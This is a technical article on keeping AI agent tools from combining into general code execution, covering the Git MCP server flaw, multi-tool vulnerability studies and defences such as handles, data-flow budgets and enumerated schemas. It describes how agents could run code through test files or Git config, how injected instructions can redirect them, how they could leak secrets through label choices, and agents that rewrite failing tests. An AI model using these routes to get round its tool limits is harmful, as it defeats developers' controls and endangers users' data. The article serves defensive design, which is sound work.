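# Designing AI agent tools that cannot be combined into general code execution

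## What makes a set of limited tools as powerful as a shell?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by producing text and by taking actions with tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by name with arguments, such as one that searches the web, saves a file or looks up a customer's order. Some agents also have a shell, a program that can start any other program on the computer. Developers who think a shell gives a language model too much power can leave it out and supply narrower tools instead.

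Whether limiting an agent's tools works depends on what the tools can do together. Composition means using several tools in sequence so that the result of one feeds another. Agents need composition for almost any task of more than one step, but it can also give them the equivalent of the shell that the developers left out. A tool set is effectively general if an agent can use it to get a program of its choosing executed. The design problem is to keep a tool set from becoming effectively general without giving up too much utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

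### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request that names a tool and lists the arguments. Ordinary software around the model carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another request or gives its final answer. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the same loop and stresses that the model receives the whole context at every step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and all earlier calls with their results.

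The developer describes each tool in a schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to language models. Its *Tools* (2026) gives the simple example of `get_weather`, which has one required argument, `location`, a string described as "City name or zip code". When the model calls the tool with "New York", the tool returns a line of text with the temperature and sky conditions.

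The description is only advice to the model, and the type accepts any text, so `location` is a free-form string. The designer could instead use an enumerated parameter, which accepts only values from a fixed list, such as the names of forty cities.

Model Context Protocol also gives the example of a tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query and runs the query on a database. The query is a string, like the weather tool's location, but the database engine executes it, whereas a weather service looks the location up. The engine is an interpreter, which here means any program that treats text as instructions, including shells and build systems. A tool whose arguments can reach an interpreter or another high-impact operation is a sink. The risk is clear from the name `execute_sql`, but many sinks have harmless-sounding names, and their argument types don't show what the code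 behind the schema does. Someone who reviews a tool set by reading its schemas can easily miss them.

### Text, a carrier and an interpreter

A set of limited tools is effectively as powerful as a shell when three conditions hold. The agent controls some text, usually because at least one argument is a free-form string. A tool stores that text in a carrier, which is a place where one tool leaves data that another later picks up. An interpreter later reads the carrier and runs its contents.

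*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a study of security flaws that span several tools, distinguishes two ways one tool can depend on another. In a direct dependency, the model copies part of one tool's result into the next tool's arguments, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool takes it. In an indirect dependency, one tool stores data in a carrier and another uses it later, as when one tool saves a file and another runs it. The study lists files, database records, retrieval indexes and caches as common carriers.

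A shell tool passes its argument straight to an interpreter, so it needs no separate carrier and is easy to spot and leave out. With a carrier, one tool can supply the text and another can run the interpreter. The two tools may come from different developers, and neither looks dangerous on its own.

The ingredients also have to work together. Text in a folder that no interpreter reads never runs. An interpreter that accepts only arithmetic formulas will run what the agent wrote, but the tool set still falls far short of general code execution. A designer can therefore prevent general code execution by restricting what the agent may write, keeping the carrier out of the interpreter's reach, or replacing the interpreter with a weaker one.

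The smallest useful example has two tools. `write_file` takes a path and some content and saves the content at that path. `run_tests` takes no arguments, runs a software project's automated tests, and returns the report. Its schema is as strict as possible because it accepts only an empty set of arguments, as the Model Context Protocol recommends for tools without parameters.

An agent that can only write files and call `run_tests` has, for practical purposes, a shell, because a test file is a program and the test runner executes whatever it contains. The agent can save any program as a test and then call `run_tests`, which runs it with the permissions of the test runner's process. The test report can include the program's output, which the agent can read and use to write the next program.

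Blocking `write_file` from changing the test folder does not fix the problem, because tests also run the project's ordinary code, and the agent's job is to change that code. Removing `run_tests` would stop the agent from combining the two tools to execute code it has written, but a coding agent needs to run tests to find out whether its changes work.

Wu and colleagues describe a longer chain of the same kind. A user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable given the request, but together the steps pass content from an unknown web page to an interpreter. Testing each tool in isolation would not reveal this flaw. Such chains are also common in real software. Of the 365 flaws the study confirmed in a sample of 20 open-source agent applications, 302 needed more than one tool.

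### Computation and effects

No interface can stop an agent from running programs altogether, because a language model with somewhere to keep notes can carry out a program's steps itself.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves this for one model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. A deterministic model that reads inputs of bounded length is formally a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, so there are many computations it cannot perform. Schuurmans added a loop around the model and an external memory, which is a simple table of names and values. In each cycle, the loop fetches the next prompt from memory, passes it to the model, and stores any assignments of values it finds in the output. One of the stored values determines the next prompt. Schuurmans kept the code around the model too simple to account for the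 result by itself.

The system simulates a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer. This machine has 15 states and two tape symbols, so each cycle starts from one of 30 combinations of state and symbol. One state acts the same way on both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Without changing the model's weights, Schuurmans gave it the prompt for each case with randomness switched off, and it produced the correct output every time. If every possible step is correct, then by induction so is every computation made of those steps.

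The proof has practical limits. It assumes unbounded memory, which no real agent or computer has. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and prompts with an "else" branch never worked reliably. The method also needs one call to a large model for each elementary step, so a calculation that takes an ordinary processor a moment could take an agent years. A narrow interface can therefore make computation slow and expensive for an agent, but cannot rule it out in principle. A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), reached the same conclusion for a language model with no external memory, provided that its chain of thought may grow without bound.

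An interface can limit an agent's effects. Schuurmans's machine could in principle compute anything, but it changed only the content of its own table. An agent needs software outside the model to delete a customer's record, send a message or install a program. If none of an agent's ten tools passes the agent's text to an interpreter, then everything the agent does to the outside world is a sequence of those ten operations, however much computing went into choosing it. If one tool does pass text to a general interpreter, the agent is limited only by what the interpreter's process has permission to access. In the `run_tests` example, this could be a single folder with no network connection, or the developer's whole machine, including stored passwords. A designer therefore has to decide which outside interpreters run the agent's text and what those interpreters can access.

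### Three sources of harm

Most research on agent security concentrates on prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of separation between prompt and data. An operating system can mark memory as data that the processor must not execute, but a language model has no equivalent, since every part of its context can influence its next action. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the news, and a web page that the agent retrieves contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, which an agent with a shell can carry out. In another, there is no hidden instruction, but the user tells the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a forged one.

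Harm can also occur without an attacker. The model might make a mistake, such as inventing a file name or mistaking the live database for the test copy. It may also pursue something it was not asked to do. For example, an agent asked to fix some code might rewrite the failing test instead, or look for access that the task does not need.

Defences against injection address only the attacker. Kim and colleagues built one that splits the agent into a part that handles trusted data and a less privileged part that handles everything else. On both benchmarks they used, the rate of attacked tasks fell to zero. Their threat model covers an outsider who plants data where the agent will read it, but it explicitly excludes hallucination, the model's invention of false content. If a model deletes the wrong folder while working only from trusted text, this type of defence has no untrusted data to block.

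A narrow interface limits the calls a model can make, whatever its reasons for making them. If no tool can delete a folder, the agent cannot delete one, whether it is misled by a forged web page, misreads something, or pursues an unwanted goal. The interface does not prevent harm through actions the tools permit. An agent allowed to email any address can still send a damaging email for any of these reasons.

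### Older principles

Computer security researchers worked out much of this before language models existed. The principle of least privilege, which comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. They justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when there is no attacker. They also advised designers to deny access by default and list what is permitted, because a forgotten entry then causes a refusal, which someone soon notices.

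Agents commonly depart from the principle of least privilege. Kim and colleagues observe that by default an agent can call any of its tools at any time. But limiting each tool's privileges to the minimum would not be enough. `write_file` and `run_tests` might each have only the privileges the job requires and still be as powerful as a shell when combined. The principle has to apply to the whole set of tools, including the process in which the tests run.

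*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it with debugging output. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to keep the two separate. Hardy considered having it check the file name, but each check would either block a legitimate use or miss a sensitive file. An agent's file tool is in a similar position when it uses the developer's permissions on a path that the model wrote.

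Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A capability both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so the compiler needs no file name. Agent tools use a weaker version called a handle, a short identifier that the system issues to stand for an object, so the agent never writes the object's address or content. The July revision of Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, and servers that must remember something between calls now issue handles, which the model passes back as ordinary arguments. In the standard's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its identifier, and another uses that identifier to add an item. Model Context Protocol warns that where callers identify themselves, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and that the server should check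 the caller's authority on every call. Without this check, the server can act on an object that the caller has no right to use, as the compiler did.

The last of these older ideas concerns the language in which a tool's argument is written. In *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advised authors on the World Wide Web to use the least powerful language suitable for the purpose. They were mainly concerned with the reuse of published information, and Mendelsohn (2012) later objected to readers who turned the advice into a general law of design. Applying it to agent tools therefore extends what they wrote, but their reasoning carries over. The more a language can express, the harder it is to determine what a given text in it will do, and for the most powerful languages there is generally no way to find out except by running the program. They add that less powerful languages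 are usually easier to secure. A server can completely check an argument that must be a date or one of five regions before anything happens, which is not always possible when the argument may be any program.

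## How do harmless tools combine into code execution, and how can that be prevented?

In January 2026 the security company Cyata described how two MCP servers that Anthropic maintains could together run any command on a user's computer, though neither offered a shell. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a group of tools. One of the two, `mcp-server-git`, offers tools for Git, which software developers use to record successive versions of their files. The other, the Filesystem server, offers tools for reading and writing files. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, told The Hacker News (2026) that the Git server is the standard one that other developers are supposed to copy.

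### A settings file that contains commands

A Git repository is a project with a hidden folder called `.git`, which holds Git's records of the project and a configuration file. Most settings in that file are simple preferences, such as the author's name, but others name an external command for Git to run. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022), a notice about an earlier flaw, mentions that some settings cause Git to execute arbitrary commands. This is a deliberate feature that lets programmers adapt Git to their needs, but it also makes Git an interpreter for commands carried in the configuration file.

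The feature adds little risk for a human user, because anyone who can edit the file can usually run commands anyway. An agent with a file tool and no shell has no other way to run commands, so being able to edit the file gives it a power that its developers meant to withhold. The security notes in Git's docs warn against running Git in a folder whose `.git` directory comes from an untrusted source. If an agent can write to `.git`, its own project may become such a folder.

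According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the Filesystem server could write a configuration file containing commands, and the Git server ran Git, which executed them. The Git server's `git_init` tool could create a new repository at any path, so an agent could place one wherever its file tool had permission to write. The schemas of both servers listed tools for saving text and recording changes, but contained nothing about running commands.

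Cyata had prompt injection in mind, for example through a project's README, but Git would run the same commands if a model wrote a bad configuration file by mistake.

### What the repairs removed

Cyata first reported the unchecked paths to Anthropic on June 24, 2025, but Anthropic did not accept the report. In July, Cyata sent a second report that included code execution. Anthropic reopened the matter that month and accepted the report in September. The missing path checks seem to have looked minor until Cyata combined them with a second server. Public severity ratings also don't account for such combinations, because each rating describes one flaw in one package. All three flaws are rated "medium" in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

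For the first fix, the maintainers deleted the `git_init` tool in version 2025.9.25 because the Git server was meant to work only on existing repositories, according to *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The second repair added a check on paths. Previously, the person who started the server could restrict it to one repository, but the server never checked the paths in later calls against that restriction. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server now finds the true locations of the permitted repository and the requested path, following any symbolic links, and refuses a path outside that repository.

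The third repair changed how the server checks arguments. Two tools, `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, passed a free-form string to Git's command line. The string was supposed to name a version of the project, but if it was written like an option, Git treated it as one, and some options overwrite files. The server now rejects values that begin with a hyphen and confirms that the value names something in the repository, according to the United States government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025). That record and INCIBE's give 2025.12.17 as the repaired version for the path and argument flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* gives 2025.12.18, as do Cyata and Arghire, in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*.

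The argument check completely closes the flaw it addresses, because the name of an existing version cannot also be an instruction to overwrite a file. The other two repairs close only one route to code execution. An agent can no longer use the Git server to create a repository in a convenient place, and a server restricted to one project can no longer operate outside it. But a developer will often give both servers the same project, which is already a repository. If the file tool can write inside the project's `.git` folder, the agent still controls text that Git treats as commands, and something outside the Git server has to prevent this. Cyata observes that some file-writing tools have become more restricted since its research, and advises organisations to audit which servers run together.

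GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes a fourth flaw, which appeared soon afterwards. `git_add`, the tool that selects files for the next recorded version of a project, accepted paths outside the repository, so private files could enter the project's history and leave the computer when that history was shared. The maintainers had already added a check for another path argument in the package but missed this one. They fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.14.

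### How often tools combine this way

The Git case involves only two servers, whereas the 20 applications that Wu and colleagues studied had 998 tools between them. The researchers searched the tools' source code for risky operations and counted a tool as a sink if its inputs could influence such an operation. They identified 199 sinks, about one in five tools. Working backwards from these, they found 2,388 chains of tools that might carry text to a sink. They then ran the applications with GPT-5.1 as the model and confirmed flaws in 19 of them. Most of these flaws required several tools.

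| What the sink does | Flaws | Text from a malicious user | Text from outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a command | 121 | 82 | 39 |
| Requests a network address | 97 | 44 | 53 |
| Executes program code | 79 | 53 | 26 |
| Queries a database | 45 | 29 | 16 |
| Fills in a template | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| Total | 365 | 225 | 140 |

Commands and program code account for 200 of the flaws, so more than half led to the kind of execution that a developer hopes to prevent by leaving out the shell.

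In 225 of the flaws, the attacker is the user. These are serious for a company that runs an agent for the public on its own machines, but they matter much less for an assistant on someone's own computer, where the user can run commands anyway. For that kind of agent the relevant total is 140, of which 65 involve commands or program code. Wu and colleagues also revised their requests until the agent followed a chain five times in a row, so their counts show which chains an agent can follow but give little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

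The method probably undercounts because it excludes tools whose risky operation always receives the same fixed input. On a strict reading, this would exclude `run_tests`, which always starts the same test runner. A designer should treat any tool that starts an interpreter on a carrier as a sink, even if the tool takes no arguments.

### Drawing the graph

Wu and colleagues built their chains from direct dependencies between tools and indirect ones, which pass through a carrier. Before releasing an agent, a designer can map the same dependencies as a graph, with each tool as a point and each possible transfer of text as an edge.

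Consider an agent that maintains a company's online staff handbook with five tools:

| Tool | Free-form arguments | Result | Use of the handbook folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | web address | text of the page | none |
| `read_file` | path | text of the file | reads |
| `write_file` | path, content | confirmation | writes |
| `build_site` | none | log of the build | reads |
| `post_message` | message to the staff channel | confirmation | none |

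Three tools return text (`fetch_page`, `read_file` and `build_site`), and four accept a free-form string, so there are twelve direct edges, including two from a tool to itself. The shared handbook folder adds two indirect edges, from `write_file` to `read_file` and to `build_site`.

A designer should keep the many edges that look pointless, such as using a build log as a web address, because a model that follows an injected instruction can make calls that serve no sensible purpose. Wu and colleagues had a language model discard chains that no realistic task would need, which makes sense for testers with limited time.

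The next step is to mark the sinks. Only `build_site` leads to general code execution, because it starts a build system that runs any commands named in a settings file in the handbook folder and executes code in the page templates. The other two sinks also deserve attention. `post_message` can spread private information to the whole staff, and `fetch_page` contacts an address the model wrote, which might belong to an internal server or contain private data.

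`build_site` takes no arguments, so no tool can pass text to it directly. Its only incoming edge is from `write_file`, through the folder. One path to the build system runs from `fetch_page` to `write_file` to `build_site` and carries text from the web. Another starts at `write_file` and carries text that the model wrote itself. A reviewer who looks only for untrusted data can easily miss this second path.

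Removing the edge from `fetch_page` to `write_file` would keep web pages out of the build system, but the model could still write a harmful program on its own. Removing the edge from `write_file` to `build_site` would block both routes. In a larger graph, the designer has to remove enough edges to block every path to the interpreter, and the smallest set that does this is usually close to the interpreter.

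### Removing an edge

The most direct method is to keep the files the agent can write separate from the files the interpreter executes. The handbook's pages could go in one folder, and its templates, settings and plug-ins in another that `write_file` cannot reach. The build system would take its instructions only from the second folder.

Git has a partial version of this separation. Hooks are programs that Git runs at certain points, and according to Git's manual page on hooks, Git ignores a hook file unless it is marked as executable. Cyata found that neither the Filesystem server nor the file tools in code editors set this mark, so an agent could write a hook but Git would not run it. The separation failed for the configuration file, because Git runs the commands named there without requiring any file to be marked as executable.

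Designers therefore need to protect every file from which an interpreter takes instructions, and a large program may have many. Jeff King, a Git developer, warned in a 2017 mailing-list discussion that a great many of Git's settings can cause commands to run. He thought that anyone who tried to mark the unsafe ones would probably miss some, and that a list of safe settings was clearly better. He also worried that restricting the settings for all Git users would disrupt many people's work.

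An agent's developer can prevent that problem by making the file tool refuse every path inside `.git`. The agent can still record changes through the Git tools, which write to that folder in fixed ways, and the developer can add a narrow tool for any setting the agent needs to change. The file tool must also refuse paths in the folders above the project. The flaw in GitHub's 2022 notice arose because Git, when run outside a repository, could use settings from a `.git` folder in a folder above.

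Handles are useful when one tool needs another tool's output but the model doesn't need to copy it. Wu and colleagues recommend that tools pass each other typed objects or file handles, each with a record of the tool that produced it, its content type, and whether the content came from the user or from outside. Later tools would accept only the types and fields they need. In the handbook agent, `fetch_page` could store a web page and return its handle, and a new tool could copy a quotation from the stored page into the handbook. The build system would accept objects of type "page" from the agent but not objects of type "settings".

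A handle protects less when the agent has to read the web page, for example to summarise it. The text then enters the model's context, and the model can copy it into any free-form tool argument.

The other method is to ensure that the program receiving the agent's text treats it only as data. A template is a page with gaps for a program to fill, and many template languages also allow pieces of code. If the agent writes the template, the template engine executes any code in it. If the developer writes the template and the agent supplies only a value for a gap, the engine can copy that value onto the page as ordinary text. Wu and colleagues suggest marking text from users and outside sources, and refusing any call that would use it as a template or a database query.

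Whether text can cause code to run depends on the program that reads it, so no file format is safe in itself. Git's configuration file, for example, is plain text, but Git can run commands named in it. Web browsers run scripts in the pages they load, so the handbook's build system must convert any scripts in the agent's text into visible characters.

The handbook agent could use all of these methods. `write_page` would replace `write_file` and accept a page's handle and new text. It would save the text in the folder for pages, and the build system would insert it into fixed templates. The agent would lose little, because it could still write and correct every page, though a person would have to change the layout or install a plug-in.

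### Checking the whole tool set first

Some edges have to stay because the agent's work depends on them. The handbook agent must read a page before it can tell the staff what has changed, so text has to pass from `read_file` to `post_message`. A developer can still decide that certain tools should never be available in the same session.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes software that automates this decision. Each tool has a policy that states, among other things, how sensitive its data may be, whether it sends data outside the organisation, and in which parts of the network it may run. Before a session starts, the software combines the policies of all the requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each rule, so adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy. If the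 combined policy contradicts itself, the software refuses the set of tools.

Their work also shows why checking tools in pairs is not enough. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but there is no zone where all three may run.

Schneider and colleagues tested every combination of 16 policies covering 32 tools. The default mode refused 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser mode, which lets tools handle data above their sensitivity level as long as the data stays inside the organisation, refused 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three. These rates depend on how the organisation has classified its tools. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent could still complete, but the catalogue suggests that many would be blocked. For example, both modes refuse a session in which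 the agent can read local files and search the web, because the file reader handles confidential data and the search tool sends requests outside.

Schneider and colleagues defend strictness because a developer can notice and correct a wrong refusal, but nobody can undo a leak. They also suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions. However, their rules do little about code execution, because even a system that combines policies perfectly will not catch a danger that the policies do not describe. Both modes allow file writing and code execution in the same session, since the two tools handle data at the same level and neither sends it outside.

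### Rules about the order of calls

A developer can allow a combination under conditions that software checks before each call, instead of banning it. For the handbook agent, a rule might allow `build_site` to run after a settings change only if a person has approved the change.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the defences in use today mostly apply rules to individual calls or prompts. Developers who want a rule about several steps have to program it afresh for each application, which makes it hard to audit or reuse. Several systems from 2026 offer a general language for such rules:

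- In *Sapien* (2026), the developer describes the permitted sequences of calls, and a call goes ahead only if the sequence so far could still become one of them. The rules can also compare data between steps, for example by requiring that the agent edit the same page that it opened earlier.
- *MENTOR* (2026) combines rules about order with limits on arguments. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent which call has to come first or how to correct the arguments, so the agent may still be able to finish the task.
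- *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) adds rules about what must happen later. Some earlier systems could require a backup before a deletion, for instance, but could not require the agent to close an account after using it.

Some evidence suggests that these checks need to consider combinations explicitly. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares three versions of a system that approves or refuses tool calls. All three judged 20 test scenarios correctly, but errors appeared when the researchers removed the reasoning about combined tools. The test set is small, and the paper leaves longer chains and delayed effects to future work.

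Some of the systems also rely on language models. *Sapien* can pass conditions written in ordinary language to a model, and *MENTOR* uses one to interpret the task and some of the tools' results. Those parts of the check can fail in the same ways as the agent. Rules based only on the order of calls are more predictable, but they can also block harmless actions. For example, a ban on posting messages after reading a private file would stop a leak, but it would also stop the agent from posting an unrelated notice that the canteen is closed.

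### Following the data

A more precise rule follows the data itself. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach to every value a budget, which is the set of destinations that the value may still reach. Each destination consists of an operation and a scope, such as sending email to a certain list or saving files in a certain folder. When a tool combines several values, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them share. The tool's own description, called a manifest, can remove more. For a tool *t* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and output *y*, the rule is:

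*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Here *B* is a budget, Pass(*t*) is the largest budget the tool's manifest allows for its output, and ∩ keeps only the shared members.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both, and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every call, but the result is a leak. Suppose the salaries may go only to the user's screen or the personnel folder, while the industry figures may go to the screen, any company folder, or the distribution list. If the summarising tool adds no limits of its own, the summary may go only to the places allowed for both, which are the screen and the personnel folder. The system therefore blocks the email. Translating or reformatting the summary doesn't get around the block, because every new version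 keeps the same limits.

Each step can remove destinations but cannot add any, so data can reach a destination only if every source that contributed to it allowed that destination at the start. A person can make an exception by issuing a signed token that works once, for that request and that data.

The budgets are also more precise than a single label such as "confidential". Ten possible destinations form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets that a value might be allowed to reach. A system with one label per value would need 1,024 labels to distinguish these sets, whereas a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries.

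Once the language model has read the salaries, nobody can tell which of its later words depend on them. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context and applies it to whatever the model writes next, so it may block a harmless email later in the same session. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate scenarios. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

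The main results look better. Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks, three times each. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25.2% and 67.8%, depending on the model, to between 0 and 4.8%. Utility was 100% without ChainCaps and between 96% and 100% with it. Each check added about a tenth of a millisecond. The researchers chose attacks that exploit combinations of tools, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often ordinary agents would suffer such attacks.

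ChainCaps's protection depends heavily on its manifests. In a separate test with manifests written by experts, it blocked every attack and let every legitimate task finish. With manifests written using a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the legitimate tasks failed. A dishonest tool developer could also write a manifest that hides what a tool does, and ChainCaps would accept it. The system covers only explicit flows, in which data visibly passes from one call to another, so it cannot detect information that escapes through the pattern of the agent's actions.

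Running a program can be one of the destinations, so a developer can give text from the web a budget that excludes it. Jiang and colleagues still report that most of the remaining failures involved agents that wrote a script and ran it later, sent data through a shell, or followed injected instructions. ChainCaps monitors calls between the agent and its tools, but not what an interpreter does after it starts. The researchers suggest adding operating system inspection or network monitoring. Budgets also don't stop a harmful program that the model writes by mistake in a session with only trusted data, because that data has no restrictions for the program to inherit. In the handbook agent, fixed templates and a read-only settings file would stop that program too, because the build system would never execute the agent's text.

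## What does a typed or enumerated parameter rule out?

The handbook agent was safe because the build system never executed the agent's text. A designer can also limit what text the agent can write. Each argument's type rules out every value that does not belong to it. If only a few values remain, the developer can check in advance what each one does.

The table below orders the common types by how much they let an agent express, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among *n* values carries at most log₂(*n*) bits.

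| Parameter type | Example | Possible values | Most information per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | whether to include slow tests | 2 | 1 bit |
| Enumerated value | one of four test suites | 4 | 2 bits |
| Bounded integer | 1 to 10 passengers | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Handle | one of 500 stored documents | 500 | 9 bits |
| String with a fixed grammar | a date with a four-digit year | about 3.65 million | 21.8 bits |
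| Free-form string | 1,000 characters of plain English text | 95¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 6,570 bits |

The order is only a guide. An integer between one and a billion carries about 30 bits, more than the date. Strings with a fixed grammar vary most, because they include database queries and web addresses for any site. Their contents also need checking.

The number of values a parameter accepts is also a poor measure of how much damage one of them can do. A boolean that confirms deleting an account has only two values, but it can do more harm than a text parameter that saves a long note in a private folder. The advantage of a short list is that someone can review every entry.

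### From any command to eight

Suppose an agent has a shell tool, and its logs show that it uses the tool almost entirely to run a project's tests. The tool's schema, in the format that Anthropic uses, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "description": "Run a command in the project folder",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": { "type": "string" }
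    },
    "required": ["text"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The developer could begin by having the server always start the test runner and letting the agent supply only a string of options. This gives limited protection. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks compiled by an open community of specialists, describes a badly designed tool that should run one shell command but fails to prevent others. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that an agent restricted to particular commands, such as the one that finds files, may still be able to run any code if the server doesn't clean the arguments properly.

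The next step is to split the options into separate arguments, one for which tests to run and one for how much detail to report. As long as both are strings, the agent could still name a test file anywhere on the computer. The developer therefore replaces each string with a list:

```json
{
  "name": "run_tests",
  "description": "Run one of the project's test suites",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
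    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "suite": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["unit", "integration", "browser", "all"]
      },
      "verbosity": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["summary", "full"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["suite", "verbosity"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last change is to the server's code, which stores a complete, developer-written command for each pair of values and starts the test runner directly, without a shell. The server uses the agent's input only to look up a command, so the input never becomes part of one.

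The agent can now make only eight different calls, and the developer can try all of them before release. None of them installs a package or deletes a folder, unless the project's own tests do so. The agent can no longer run an individual test, but the developer could restore that ability by issuing a handle for each test.

Listing a parameter's allowed values does not restrict the contents of the files that the test runner executes, so an agent that can edit those files still has the equivalent of a shell.

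### Enforcing the schema

A schema can serve only as guidance for the model, or software can enforce it while the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one. In constrained decoding, the provider turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid text. Before each pick, the software excludes every token that could not lead to a valid result. After the model has written the argument name `suite`, for instance, it can continue only with one of the four listed values. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, developers turn this on for a tool by marking it as strict, as in the second schema above.

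Constrained decoding does not help the model choose well among the allowed values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that a model may invent an answer when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it still tries to fit the schema. A list should therefore usually include a value such as "none of these".

Complicated grammars take a long time to prepare, so providers limit them. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a request may contain at most 20 strict tools, with a combined total of 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. OpenAI allows a schema up to 1,000 enumerated values, 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, and 120,000 characters across all names and listed values. If a single parameter has more than 250 text values, they may total at most 15,000 characters, so the values in a list of 1,000 can average only 15 characters each.

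The applications that Wu and colleagues searched for unsafe chains had about 50 tools each on average. Under these limits, a developer using Anthropic's models could not make that many tools strict in the same request. Anthropic advises reserving the strict setting for tools where an invalid call would cause real problems. A shop with 40,000 products also could not list them all in an enumerated parameter and would need to use handles.

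### Why the server must check again

Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions to its claim that strict tools remove the need to validate calls. The model may return a listed value with different capitalization, so a server should ignore case when comparing values, and no list should contain two values that differ only in case. On Anthropic's models, constrained decoding also doesn't enforce number ranges or string lengths, though some of Anthropic's libraries check these afterwards. For a small range, the developer can list every number, as Anthropic does for the number of passengers in a flight search. OpenAI enforces number ranges, except on customers' fine-tuned models.

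With both providers, the output may also violate the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. A server that acted on an incomplete call could do something nobody intended.

Other reasons for checking apply regardless of the provider's software. An MCP server receives calls from programs that other people wrote, and it cannot verify whether they used constrained decoding. A schema also cannot contain facts that change between calls, so it can require a handle to have the right form but cannot show whether this caller may use it. OWASP recommends that the systems behind the tools check every request against their security rules instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed.

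Security therefore depends on the server's check. Constrained decoding mainly reduces failed calls, because with it the model rarely writes something the server must refuse.

### Leaking a secret through a list

Even with both checks, an agent can pass on information through its choice of permitted values. If one call carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, then *k* calls carry at most *k* × log₂(*n*) bits. An observer who can also see when each call happens may learn a little more.

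A support agent that can put one of 64 topic labels on a public help request can reveal up to 6 bits with each label, since 2⁶ is 64. If the agent has read a 256-bit secret key, a common length for encryption keys, it can spell out the whole key in 43 calls (256 / 6 is about 42.7). Someone who knows which 6 bits each label stands for can then read the key from the public page. A free-form comment could reveal the same key in one call.

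Shortening the list makes surprisingly little difference. With 32 labels instead of 64, each call carries 5 bits, and the key takes 52 calls.

Limiting how often the agent may call the tool only delays the leak. At five calls an hour, the whole key leaks in less than nine hours. OWASP classes rate limits as a way to reduce the damage from a problem, not to prevent the problem, because they give people more time to notice it.

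A cap on the total number of calls limits the total leak. After 20 calls, an observer has at most 120 bits of the key, and the remaining 136 bits leave far too many possibilities to try. But if the count resets every session, three sessions are enough to leak the whole key, so the cap has to last as long as the secret does. A cap also does little to protect short secrets. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so three labels can reveal it. It is better to keep such a secret out of the agent's context.

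### When choices accumulate

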